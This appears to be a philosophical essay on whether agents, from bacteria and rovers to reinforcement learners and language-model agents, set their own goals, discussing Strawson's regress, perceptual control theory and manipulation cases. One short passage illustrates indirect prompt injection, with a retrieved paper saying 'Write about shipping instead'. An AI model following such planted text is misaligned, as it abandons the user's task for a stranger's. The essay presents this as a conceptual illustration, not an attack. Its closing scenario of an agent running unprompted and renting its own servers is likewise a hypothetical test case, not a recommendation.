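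Researchers separate cognition from self-production for practical purposes. Froese and colleagues report that Bourgine and Stewart separate them so that artificial agents can count as cognitive without being alive. Beer studies an agent's behaviour by taking its existence for granted and treating the conditions that would destroy it as fixed limits. Neither approach is an argument that self-maintenance is irrelevant to autonomy, and Beer himself calls the separation somewhat artificial because an animal's behaviour is closely tied to how it stays alive.

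Farnsworth supports the functional view more directly, although he requires closure for autonomy. He holds that an algorithm could capture the whole behaviour of *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, and that electronic circuits could in principle implement the same algorithm. He also describes self-production as a set of functions that almost any medium might perform. A functionalist would ask why circuits that already reproduced everything that determines what *Stentor* pursues would also need to perform the functions of self-production.

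A patient whose kidneys have failed relies on a dialysis machine that she did not make and cannot repair, but nobody thinks this makes her choice of career any less her own. The organisational view can accept this, because her cells still maintain themselves. But suppose surgeons could gradually replace her organs and then her nerve cells with durable parts that a clinic serviced once a year, while she continued to reason, doubt and change her mind as before. By the end, she would maintain hardly any of the processes that constituted her. The organisational view implies that at some point her goals would have stopped being her own, which is hard to believe.

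Bacteria create the opposite difficulty for functionalists. A bacterium maintains itself very well but has only a few simple ways of adjusting what it pursues. If only the pattern of causes matters, a well-programmed heating system might be more autonomous than a bacterium. Some functionalists would accept this, while others might reply that the bacterium's pattern is richer than it looks because its metabolism constantly changes how it responds.

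### Two rovers that disagree only about maintenance

To see where the two views would differ in practice, suppose that two rovers form their goals in exactly the same way, and that this process is rich enough to satisfy any functionalist. Engineers service one rover every night. The other carries a workshop that makes all the rover's parts, including the workshop's own, from minerals the rover collects. Its goals include finding those minerals, and if it fails to find them, the workshop stops. The serviced rover collects the same minerals, but its engineers throw them away.

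| System | Organisational view | Functional view |
|---|---|---|
| Heating system | Not autonomous, because its targets do not help to maintain it | Not autonomous, because its way of setting targets is too simple |
| Serviced rover | Not autonomous, because others maintain it | Autonomous |
| Self-building rover | Autonomous | Autonomous, for the same reason as the serviced rover |
| Bacterium | Autonomous | Minimally autonomous at best |

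The two views also call for different tests. A functionalist would run tests like those for joint dependence. A supporter of the organisational view would also stop the rovers from achieving their goals and observe how this affected them. If neither could collect minerals for a year, the self-building rover would break down, while the serviced rover would still be in good condition.

Nobody can yet run this comparison. Froese and Di Paolo describe the criticism that evolved robots consist of passive parts, whereas the molecules in a cell are active in themselves and can combine to produce new kinds of activity. The experimenter also decides in advance what counts as the individual robot. Froese and Di Paolo suggest instead using artificial evolution to find starting conditions from which a self-maintaining system might emerge without anyone specifying it. They conclude that their simulation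 did not meet all the criteria for constitutive autonomy.

The disagreement would be partly empirical if self-maintenance affected how goals develop. When the patient's body adapted to the poisonous drug, what was good for the patient changed, although nobody had planned for it. Perhaps only agents that maintain themselves can keep adjusting their goals to new needs in this way. If engineers repeatedly failed to build a serviced machine that could do this, the organisational view would gain some support, though a functionalist could say that self-maintenance was only the usual way to produce the right pattern.

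If engineers built a machine that forms, questions and abandons its goals as an animal does, further tests of its behaviour would not settle whether it was autonomous. Di Paolo and Iizuka hold that autonomy concerns what a system is, not what it does, so they would presumably still deny that the machine was autonomous. They would have to explain why being maintained by someone else should make it less self-governing than an animal.

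## Where the rule that sets the goals comes from

Engineers wrote the rule that the self-building rover uses to choose its goals, as they did for the serviced rover. The self-building rover's workshop can replace every part, but each new computer will still run the original rule. Similarly, a bacterium inherits its way of responding to food from its parent cell. The condition requires an agent's goal to vary with the agent and its surroundings, but doesn't specify who decided how it should vary.

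### A rule for choosing rules

In the notation g = f(s, e), the two-factor rover's state s and surroundings e determine its goal g. But its builders chose f, including the figure of 20 per cent below which it always recharges. If the rover could adjust that figure, it would still do so by a rule that somebody chose. It might add 5 points whenever it reaches a charger with less than 3 per cent left, and subtract 1 after each week in which that doesn't happen. Three such arrivals in a week would raise the figure from 20 to 35. Nobody outside the rover picked 35, but somebody picked the 5, the 1 and the 3. A further rule could adjust those, but it would contain figures of its own.

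Each of these steps moves something from the rule f to the state s. A figure that changes while the rover runs is part of its state, and the method of changing it becomes part of f. However many rules the rover has for choosing its rules, an engineer could write them all as one larger rule, which the rover did not choose. The regress is that an agent either did not choose the rule that sets its goals or chose it by a higher rule, to which the same applies.

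Two rules that revised each other would not escape the regress, because the original pair must have come from somewhere. Picking the rule by tossing a coin wouldn't help either, because the agent wouldn't have chosen the rule, just as the coin rover did not choose its goals.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, applies a regress of this kind to people. Slightly shortened, his Basic Argument is:

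1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and brought it about.
4. She could make such a choice only in the light of principles she already had, such as preferences, values and ideals.
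5. To be responsible for the choice, she must also have chosen those principles, in the light of earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

Strawson means a very strong kind of responsibility, one that would make it at least intelligible to say that someone justly deserves eternal torment or bliss. He accepts that people can change themselves. A timid man may resolve to be bolder and succeed, but his wish to change, his method and his success all result from how he already was.

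The argument does not assume determinism, and Strawson thinks giving up determinism would not help. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that people make themselves through certain difficult choices, such as between duty and desire, because the outcome of their effort of will is partly undetermined. Strawson asks why a person whose effort turns out well is not merely lucky. He also considers a self that stands apart from a person's character and makes the final decision. But that self would decide as it does because of the way it is, and the regress would begin again.

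Strawson's Basic Argument is about moral responsibility, but one of its steps is that "true self-determination" is impossible. If so, no autonomous agent exists, and the condition that an autonomous agent's goals must depend on both itself and its environment is only trivially true, which makes it useless.

Strawson says the second step is the one opponents must resist. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that common sense both supports and contradicts the requirement that people create themselves, and considers Strawson's argument unsound.

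The third step is also demanding, because Strawson insists in *The Bounds of Freedom* that one must have decided to be a certain way, as well as having caused oneself to be that way. This is a problem for Farnsworth, who suggests that self-assembly offers a basis for answering the Basic Argument. An organism that builds itself also builds in the patterns that later produce its behaviour, but as an embryo it builds its brain without deciding what it will later want.

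### Targets set from above

Perceptual control theory, which William Powers introduced in the 1960s, describes organisms as hierarchies of feedback controllers. Like a thermostat, each controller acts to reduce the error, which is the gap between what it perceives and its set point, or reference value.

In *Living Control Systems*, Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025) describe training 14 honey bees to land on a target with sugar water, then blowing air across it at about 3.6 metres per second. On their account, each bee was controlling its distance from the food, with a reference value of zero. Thirteen landed in every recorded trial. The bees tried several approaches but came to favour flying straight into the wind. This is good evidence that they were pursuing a goal rather than repeating a fixed movement, but it does not show where that goal came from.

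Jones and colleagues contrast organisms, which maintain their own values, with machines, which have values programmed by external agents. *Beyond reward prediction errors* goes further, claiming that controllers without their own reference values "can never be autonomous agents", whereas a living thing's reference values come from within. But a value can come from within an agent, in the sense that the agent stores and maintains it, even if the agent didn't choose it.

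In *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) proposes six levels of control in people, from spinal reflexes to systems that maintain general concepts. Each level controls the one below by setting its reference values. *The Take Control Course* gives the example of someone who wants to be successful, so she sets the goal of meeting deadlines, and to meet them she sets the goal of staying late at work.

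A rover could have a hierarchy like this. Its top loop is set to keep the battery at 60 per cent. It outputs the greatest distance the rover may be from a charger, which is 50 metres minus 2 metres for each percentage point of charge below 60. The next loop compares this limit with the actual distance and sets a target speed towards the charger of 1 centimetre per second for each metre over the limit. At 40 per cent charge, the limit is 10 metres. If the charger is 30 metres away, the rover is 20 metres over the limit, so the target speed is 20 centimetres per second. Either raising the battery to 50 per cent or moving the charger to within 10 metres of the rover would reduce the target speed to zero.

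The target speed therefore depends on both the rover and its environment, but the figure of 60 per cent depends on neither. Another loop could adjust that figure, but it would need a reference value too. Any finite hierarchy of loops has something fixed at the top. A defender of the condition therefore cannot require joint dependence at every level, and should require it only of the goals that an agent adopts and gives up while operating.

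At the top of Powers's hierarchy, the satisfaction of intrinsic reference levels, "whatever they may be", ultimately determines action. A separate organising system can change the learned controllers anywhere in the hierarchy to keep intrinsic errors small, so even a person's highest learned values can be revised, but only to serve the intrinsic levels. Powers warns that a person who treats an ideal as sacred will block this process and stop developing. He adds that people have to learn what their intrinsic levels are, if they can. It is hard to see how someone could have chosen a reference level that she has yet to discover.

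### Counting the levels

Farnsworth measures free will by counting an agent's internal levels of control, a number he calls "will-nestedness", or N. His example is a bacterium looking for glucose, which swims in a directed way while the glucose concentration is below a threshold. Once the concentration reaches the threshold, the bacterium tumbles at random, and an internal clock times the tumbling. Two set points, α and τ, govern this behaviour, and τ determines how long the tumbling lasts.

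The bacterium's goal is to experience as high a concentration as possible, but it cannot choose how to pursue that goal, because evolution fixed α and τ. Farnsworth therefore gives it an N of 1. If the bacterium could adjust α and τ according to its own plan, N would be 2. For example, a bacterium in a strong current might shorten τ because long tumbles carried it away from food. To do this for a purpose, it would need a higher objective, such as surviving and multiplying, to compare the results against.

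Farnsworth equates an N of at least 2 with what philosophers call deep freedom, the freedom to determine what one wills as well as to act on it. He thinks the second level needs only a little more computing power than the first, and expects to find it in most or all vertebrates. Frankfurt, by contrast, thought only people had second-order volitions.

But Farnsworth concedes that the highest objective must come from chance, from natural selection or something like it, or from design. It never comes from the agent's free choice, even in human beings. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that the agent alone determine the goal by which it chooses. He can keep the requirement only in a weaker form, that the agent must embody and maintain its highest objective, which even the bacterium with fixed set points does.

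A higher N also doesn't guarantee that an agent's goals are its own. Engineers could give the rover ten layers of self-adjusting thresholds, all meant to please its operator. Farnsworth would not count those layers because the rover did not build itself, but then the rover fails because it lacks organisational closure, however many levels it has.

### Two lighthouse keepers

The regress applies to everyone, but some origins seem worse than others. Agnes has kept a lighthouse for twenty years. She gradually came to love solitude and turned down a job in town because of it. Clara taught at a busy school. Last night, surgeons working for the lighthouse company secretly altered her brain so that she now forms her goals exactly as Agnes does. This morning she longs for the lighthouse and wholeheartedly approves of the longing. The surgeons have destroyed their equipment and cannot interfere again.

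Both women go out to the lamp when fog comes in, unless they are too ill to climb the stairs. Each woman's goals depend on her own state and her surroundings in the same way, so the condition cannot distinguish between them. Ferreira's view cannot distinguish between them either, because nobody has kept any authority over Clara.

Frankfurt's theory and others like it disregard where a person's attitudes came from, so on these theories Clara would be autonomous from the moment she woke up.

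Others think it matters how a person came to have her attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the intuition that if indoctrination has left someone unable to question her attitudes, her "programmers" govern her. It discusses this intuition in connection with John Christman and Alfred Mele, whose accounts emphasise a person's capacity to evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires. On this approach, a person's history matters if it has damaged that capacity or put it under someone else's control.

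Clara can still reason about whether a solitary life is worth living, and after considering the arguments carefully, she concludes that it is. But the surgeons also replaced the standards she reasons with, so she reaches the conclusion the company wanted. If that is enough to deprive her of autonomy, the origin of a person's standards must matter. Yet Agnes did not choose her standards either, and may owe them to a shy father and a childhood on a remote farm.

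The encyclopedia points out that an account is incomplete if it stipulates that some influences "pervert" a person's reasoning without explaining why those influences are a threat and others are not. Derk Pereboom and other incompatibilists reply that there is no difference to explain. On their view, mind control only draws attention to what is true whenever events beyond our control determine our motives. Anyone who thinks that Agnes is better off than Clara has to find a relevant difference between surgery and upbringing.

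### Evolution, upbringing and engineering

One difference is that the surgeons had a purpose, whereas evolution has none. That helps to explain why manipulation wrongs a person, but it explains much less about why she fails to govern herself. Parents have purposes too, and some raise a child to take over the family farm. If a lightning strike, instead of surgery, had changed Clara in exactly the same way, nobody would have used her, so she would have less to complain about. But on the first morning, her goals would seem no more her own than they do after the surgery.

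A more promising difference is that Clara already had values, and the surgeons overrode them without giving her a chance to resist. Agnes's earliest experiences didn't displace any existing values, and she had values by which to judge later influences. By this standard, building a rover is more like evolution or early childhood than like Clara's surgery, because the engineers displaced no earlier goals. Secretly rewriting the rover's software a year later would be closer to the surgery, but only if the rover had something worth calling values.

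But by this standard, a company that manufactured an adult employee with Agnes's character would not count as governing her either, because there would be no earlier person to override. Many people would still say that the company governed her, perhaps because she has had no opportunity to test her outlook against experience, as a child does over many years. If so, the problem is temporary. After ten years of lonely winters in which she could have left, and sometimes thought about it, her way of life would seem about as much her own as Agnes's. The same is true of Clara.

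This suggests that history matters largely because it affects how far an agent can revise what it started with. It also explains what is wrong with indoctrination, which may be as gradual and well-meant as an ordinary upbringing but leaves the child unable to change her mind. As sources of an agent's first standards, evolution, upbringing and engineering then differ only in degree, according to how much revision they usually allow. Training a machine combines features of all three. Strawson would object that Clara can revise her standards only by using standards that the company gave her. That is true, but Agnes depends in the same way on what her childhood gave her.

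### What is left of the condition

One reply to the regress is that self-determination does not require self-creation. *The Bounds of Freedom* describes a similar view of responsibility, on which a normal, self-aware adult is fully responsible for what she does as long as she is under no compulsion. Strawson agrees that this is right in an important sense, but denies that it amounts to ultimate responsibility. The weaker sense may be enough for autonomy, since the question of whether a rover is autonomous does not involve whether it deserves eternal punishment.

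This reply leaves the condition intact as a claim about how an agent with a given rule must be involved in setting its goals. But it gives no reason to object to what the surgeons did. Anyone who thinks Clara lost some autonomy has to add a requirement about the rule itself, such as the agent being able to revise it.

Farnsworth replies that free will comes in degrees. The regress shows that no agent has unlimited depth, but some agents have more levels than others. The condition is all or nothing, so it would have to change to fit this reply. It could instead count the levels at which an agent's goals depend on both itself and its environment. A bacterium that adjusted τ to suit both its energy reserves and the current would gain a level, but one that adjusted τ by an internal clock would not. The top level would never count. Clara would still have as many levels as Agnes, so this reply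 does not help with manipulation either.

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) argue that machines that obey fixed laws can be autonomous. On the usual scientific view, dogs and chess computers are both deterministic in principle, so determinism cannot explain why people consider only the dog autonomous. The difference, they say, is that the computer has only one top-level goal, to win at chess. An autonomous system has several top-level goals, none of which is just a step towards another, and can choose which to pursue.

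Covrigaru and Lindsay hold that it does not matter where a system's goals came from. A person who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema can make an autonomous decision even if she already had both goals. In their view, a system's initial structure determines in some way every goal it will ever have. They also expect an autonomous system to have some goals that it never finishes achieving, such as keeping clean dishes in the cupboard, which continues after the dishes in the sink are washed.

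The two-factor rover does fairly well by these standards because it chooses between exploring and keeping its battery charged. But the timer rover also switches between two goals, so the ability to select goals does not clearly distinguish the two. Joint dependence could help by specifying what counts as selecting, but it would no longer be a strict requirement. Covrigaru and Lindsay think that whether a system is autonomous depends on who is judging it, and they treat most of the features on their list as evidence that makes people more inclined to call a system autonomous.

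Their defence of determinism does not answer Strawson, whose argument works whether or not determinism is true. They respond to the regress by claiming that the origin of an agent's goals is irrelevant. But they hold that once an autonomous system exists, its structure should change only from within or through its senses, and nobody should be able to alter it directly. Such a system can learn and be taught, but does not need further programming.

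This restriction separates Clara from Agnes, while allowing engineers to install whatever goals they like before they switch a rover on. But it depends on how a change reaches the agent, which is not always what matters. A cult that isolates a recruit for two years and talks him out of his old life works entirely through his eyes and ears, yet he probably can't reconsider how he lives. A surgeon who removes a brain tumour that was causing compulsive gambling alters the patient's brain directly, and the patient can now reconsider how he lives.

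## How learning machines and language-model agents come by their goals

Engineers wrote out the two-factor rover's goal-setting rule in full, but a trained machine's rule isn't written out by anyone. Its engineers choose a training procedure, and the rule develops from what happens during training. A trained rover could work like the reflex rover, the timer rover or the two-factor rover, and its engineers might have to test it to find out which.

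### A reward that somebody else chose

In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Ingel and colleagues studied, engineers usually supply a reward function, which awards points for what the agent brings about. Suppose a rover earns 20 points for an hour of exploring and nothing for an hour of recharging, and loses 100 if its battery runs flat away from a charger. After enough practice, it pursues whichever goal has the higher expected score for the next hour. If p is its chance of stranding itself while exploring, the expected score for exploring is 20 − 100p, so the rover explores when p is below 0.2.

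| Battery | Distance to charger | Chance of stranding | Expected points from exploring | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 m | 5% | 15 | Explore |
| 30% | 400 m | 40% | −20 | Recharge |
| 80% | 400 m | 2% | 18 | Explore |

Moving the charger alone can change this rover's goal, and so can charging the battery alone, so the rover meets the condition. It learned from experience when exploring is too risky, without being given a threshold. But the engineers influence that threshold through the penalty they set for stranding. If they had set it at 40 points, exploring in the second case would have been worth 4 points, and the rover would have learned to explore there.

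Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee joint dependence. In Ingel and colleagues' grid task, the fully trained agent simply went wherever the food was.

Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, would call the trained rover weakly autonomous because it chooses its own actions but pursues goals that others have defined. A strongly autonomous system sets its own goals and values and can revise them. Yamada accepts that maximising reward might produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. But current reinforcement learning lacks what Yamada calls a self-modification function, which would let an agent rebuild the criteria it uses to evaluate its actions.

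This is consistent with the rover meeting the condition, because Yamada is concerned with the reward, while the condition concerns the goal of the moment. It is less clear how anyone would recognise strong autonomy. Yamada also holds that we should judge whether an entity is autonomous by whether its behaviour allows meaningful interaction with others, whatever is going on inside it, but that behaviour may not reveal who wrote its reward function.

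Strong autonomy also brings back the regress, because any values that control how a system changes its goals must have come from somewhere too. Yamada takes the distinction from Totschnig, who expects values to have this control, according to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*.

### Choosing what to practise

Some learning agents set goals for themselves in order to practise. Researchers call them autotelic. One common way for such an agent to choose a goal is by learning progress, which is how fast it is getting better at something. A simple version works like this:

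1. For each practice goal, the agent compares its recent success rate with its earlier one.
2. It usually attempts the goal on which it has improved most, and occasionally picks one at random.
3. It learns from the attempt, updates its success rates and chooses again.

Suppose a rover can practise docking with a charger, climbing a slope or crossing soft sand. Its success rate has stayed at 95 per cent for docking and risen from 30 to 55 per cent on the slope, and it has never crossed the sand. It practises on the slope because it is improving there, and continues until it stops improving. It also occasionally picks a task at random, which lets it find out whether it can now cross the sand. A rover that sought novelty instead might watch blowing dust all day, since the dust never moves the same way twice.

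*MAGELLAN* (2025) applies this idea to a language-model agent with a large number of possible goals. The agent learns to predict its progress, even on goals it has never seen, rather than relying only on a separate record for each goal. It mastered every goal in a test environment called Little-Zoo, whereas earlier methods failed without extensive expert knowledge. It also learned to group related goals, and did about as well as a method that used groups defined by experts. This is good evidence that an agent can organise its own practice, but it does not show that the agent could have decided the purpose of that practice.

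Whether such goals depend on the environment depends partly on the time span. If the rover reconsiders its goal only between attempts, ice on the slope cannot change that goal during a climb. Over a week, however, the ice would lower the rover's success rate, and the rover would eventually go elsewhere. Its goals therefore fail the condition if it adopts a new one at each attempt, but meet it if the rover keeps the goal of mastering the slope for as long as it keeps going back. In either case, designers decided that the rover should seek progress.

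### An arm that learned to reach

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, asked how a robot could acquire goals if it started with none. They pointed out that designers usually choose both the variable a robot is to control and the mechanism that selects its current goal. They proposed that goals are summaries of rewards, which a robot can learn by fitting this formula to the rewards it receives:

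r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − x(a)‖² + remainder

Here c is the context, a is the robot's action, h(c) is the goal for that context, and x(a) is the outcome of the action. Ignoring the remainder, which collects terms that depend only on the context or only on the action, the reward is highest when the outcome matches the goal. The robot starts without knowing h or x and adjusts both until the formula predicts its rewards. Rolf and Asada showed that a formula of this kind can approximate any continuous reward function.

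They tested the idea on a simulated arm with three joints and a moving object. The reward depended on visual saliency, which is how much something stands out in an image. Seeing the hand and the object close together earned more than seeing either alone. At each step, the program:

1. took in the object's position, the hand's previous position and some irrelevant noise
2. calculated a goal from them
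3. moved the arm towards that goal, with some random variation
4. used the reward to improve its estimates of goals and outcomes, and used the movement to improve its control of the arm

The experimenters ran five trials of a million steps each. The arm learned to touch the object every time, although it received no reward for touching. Its goals came to match the object's position with an error of about 0.05, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no relation.

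Rolf and Asada ask whether these are the robot's "own" goals and leave the question open. The condition implies that they are not self-determined, because the program learned to set its goal almost entirely by the object, much as the reflex rover follows beacons, even though it had information about both the arm and the object. Engineers wrote the two-factor rover's rule, but its goals depend on both itself and its surroundings. Learning its own rule is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to meet the condition.

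The method also finds goals that are hard to attribute to anyone. Rolf and Asada applied it to about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page, with a click on a news story as the reward. They suggest that each "goal" it found could be understood as a topic that interested the visitor. Such a topic may not be anyone's goal, and it is hardly the web server's.

### Goals that begin with a prompt

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as search engines, reads the results and plans again. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, observes that current language models form their own subgoals to reach a target the user has set.

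Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, gives the example of an agent that has to produce a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches the databases and finds few papers on finance. An evaluation module registers a large gap between what the goal requires and what the evidence allows, and the agent changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI with a subsection on finance. Haidemariam's general rule is, in words:

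next goal = update(current goal, sensed situation, discrepancy, constraints)

The discrepancy is the gap that the evaluation module found. The constraints include time limits, safety rules and the user's preferences.

To apply the condition, we need to decide what counts as the agent. Sekatskaya favours treating an individual session as the agent, rather than the hardware or the model's stored parameters. The agent's state is then its plans, its notes and what it has read so far, while the user and the databases are part of its environment. If the databases had returned fifty papers on finance, the agent would have kept its original goal. It might also have kept that goal if its notes had already listed fifty such papers from an earlier search. So the revised goal depends on both the agent and its environment, whereas the first goal came from the user.

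The user's prompt stays in the session, so it becomes part of the agent's state. But storing an instruction does not make it the agent's own. The same was true of the rover that received its orders at dawn.

An agent can also treat a tool's output as an instruction. Suppose one of the papers contains the sentence "Write about shipping instead." The agent can treat this as a fact about the paper, and quote it or ignore it. But if it switches from finance to shipping, it has followed a stranger's instruction.

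The model's learned dispositions belong to the rule, since training shaped them before the session began. They can affect which goals an agent chooses even when the task is the same. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that language models and people chose different goals in a simple controlled experiment. Dispositions also matter when instructions conflict. Sekatskaya points out that companies want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims often conflict. Like someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel, the model then has to find a compromise, and its training affects which one it finds.

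| Design | What sets the current goal | What set the rule | Does the goal meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained rover | Battery level and distance to a charger | Training on the engineers' reward | Yes |
| Learning-progress rover | Its record of successes, which the terrain affects | A designer's decision to favour progress | Only over many attempts |
| Reaching arm | The object's position | Training on a reward for salient views | No |
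| Language-model agent's assigned task | The user's prompt | The model's training and the program around it | No |
| Language-model agent's subgoals | Its notes and what its tools return | The model's training and the program around it | Yes |

### When is an objective the agent's own?

By Haidemariam's definition, an agent has its "own objective" when internal feedback, rather than direct command, governs whether it keeps, revises or abandons a goal. This does not require consciousness or desire. The survey was the user's idea, but it could become the agent's own objective once the agent's evaluations determined whether it was kept, revised or abandoned. Haidemariam accepts that such a system starts from its designers' intentions, but argues that those intentions cannot fully determine how its goals develop.

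Researchers can test this definition. Among other measures, Haidemariam proposes recording how much an agent's goal changes at each revision and checking whether larger discrepancies lead to larger changes. An agent that rewrote its goals at random would score about zero.

But the definition is also very broad. Haidemariam compares an agent's own objectives to the set points that control systems maintain internally. By that standard, the solar heating system seems to have its own objective too.

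It is also debatable whether the literature-review agent revised its objective or only its plan. If the user wanted the most useful survey that the evidence would support, the agent only found a better way to produce it. If she was a banker who needed to know about finance, the agent gave up her goal. The second case better supports Haidemariam's claim that such agents do more than optimise, but the user would probably call the change a mistake.

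### Who judges success?

Rafiee and Sutton (2026) reach a much less favourable verdict in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. Enactive theories treat perceiving and thinking as skilled activity in an environment. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria for success come from the system itself.

Rafiee and Sutton think AI has made more progress on how systems evaluate themselves than on where their criteria come from. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and it cannot evaluate its answers without an outside signal. A controller such as a thermostat continuously measures how far it is from its target. A reinforcement learner can also evaluate its behaviour by what it later led to. But people supply the labels, the target and the reward function. Agents that reward themselves for learning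 progress have less rigid standards, but Rafiee and Sutton still don't consider them fully autonomous, because those standards do not arise from a need to maintain their own organisation. This criticism comes partly from within the field, since Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning.

Rafiee and Sutton group language models with supervised learning because the models imitate patterns in human writing and cannot evaluate their outputs without outside help. Haidemariam, however, describes agents with a critic, often a second call to a language model, that compares the goal with the situation and produces an internal error signal. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by withholding all outside feedback and checking whether the critic's judgements matched the real quality of the work. Even if they matched perfectly, Rafiee and Sutton could say that the critic was applying human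 standards.

They admit that their own standard is imprecise, and ask whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. If looking after a battery is enough, the two-factor rover already maintains itself. If competence counts, a rover that practised whichever skill was declining would have some claim to goals of its own. Neither rover would qualify if the standard were organisational closure.

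### Free will without chosen goals

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) thinks that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people might expect. He says free will requires an agent with beliefs and desires, alternatives to choose between, and control over its actions. An agent has control if its intentions make the difference to what it does. This means it would not have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with the same intention in similar circumstances.

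List holds that a system has these capacities if we cannot adequately explain its behaviour without treating it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat and a simple chess computer lack them because a mechanical explanation works just as well. A system with deterministic circuits can still have them, because a description of its beliefs and goals can leave several actions open even if a complete description of its circuits leaves only one.

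List's account sets no requirement on where an agent's goals come from. He compares it with the law, where a judge can hold someone responsible for a breach of contract without supposing that the person controlled how their character formed. He also imagines a military drone assigned to watch a coastline for a long time, which responds flexibly to threats nobody defined in advance. Even the commanded rover could have free will on this account if its behaviour were complex enough, although an operator chose every one of its goals. The condition concerns what explains a system's goals, whereas List asks whether those goals explain its actions, so he could accept everything Rafiee and Sutton say about reward functions.

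List answers the objection that many AI systems act only when prompted by comparing them to hibernating animals, whose agency is also on hold for part of the year. Sekatskaya agrees that most publicly available language models do not initiate action, but attributes this to companies' decision to build them to answer requests. The condition that an agent's goals depend on both itself and its environment does not require initiative either. A rover that stayed inactive until someone activated it could still meet the condition for the rest of the day.

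A weakness of List's test is that what we need in an explanation may depend on what we know. If a mathematician found a simple formula that predicted everything a robot did, the robot would no longer pass, although nothing in it had changed. List could reply that the robot never had free will, because the formula already existed before anyone found it. But then we could seldom be confident that any machine had free will.

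### Borrowed agency

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own. They say that any agency a machine seems to have reflects that of the people who created it. They argue partly, as the organisational view does, that organisms maintain themselves, whereas an AI system could not maintain itself, reproduce or make its own hardware. They also argue that an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials, while software can run on different machines, and that organisms have a history because each one comes from an earlier organism.

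The argument from history is puzzling because a bacterium and a robot both come from other agents, and it is not obvious why a parent cell passes on agency while an engineer only lends it. Soto and Sonnenschein could reasonably answer that the new bacterium maintains itself as its parent did, but then self-maintenance matters more than history.

The idea of borrowed agency fits a thermostat, because somebody wanted the room at 20 degrees, better than it fits the reaching arm. Rolf and Asada rewarded the arm for interesting views, and it came to aim at touching the object. Their purposes explain why the arm exists and why it received that reward, but its goal also depended on what it learned about its own movements.

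Soto and Sonnenschein also ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's actions had succeeded. This is close to Rafiee and Sutton's question about the source of the criteria. For a language-model agent, the answer could be both, since its critic might approve the survey and the user might later reject it.

### What more facts could settle

Some of these disagreements would shrink if we knew more about the systems. Researchers can test whether a critic's judgements are any good and investigate whether language models have stable internal states that work like beliefs and goals. List reports the objection that a model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, and agrees with philosophers who consider the question largely empirical. Sekatskaya argues that current models are weakly responsive to reasons, meaning that in at least some other situation they would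 recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Experimenters can check this by changing the reasons and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what an agent does. A language-model agent might run for a year without a prompt, revise its standards of success when they work out badly, and earn the money to rent its own servers. It would have its own objectives by Haidemariam's definition and would probably be strongly autonomous by Yamada's. List would count it as free if nobody could explain its behaviour without referring to choices. Rafiee and Sutton would have to decide whether renting servers counts as maintaining its own organisation. Soto and Sonnenschein would presumably still say no, because people would make its hardware.

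More measurements of this agent would not resolve the dispute, because the participants mean different things by "agency" and by an agent's "own" goal. They could still argue about which meaning handles other cases better, such as the dialysis patient.
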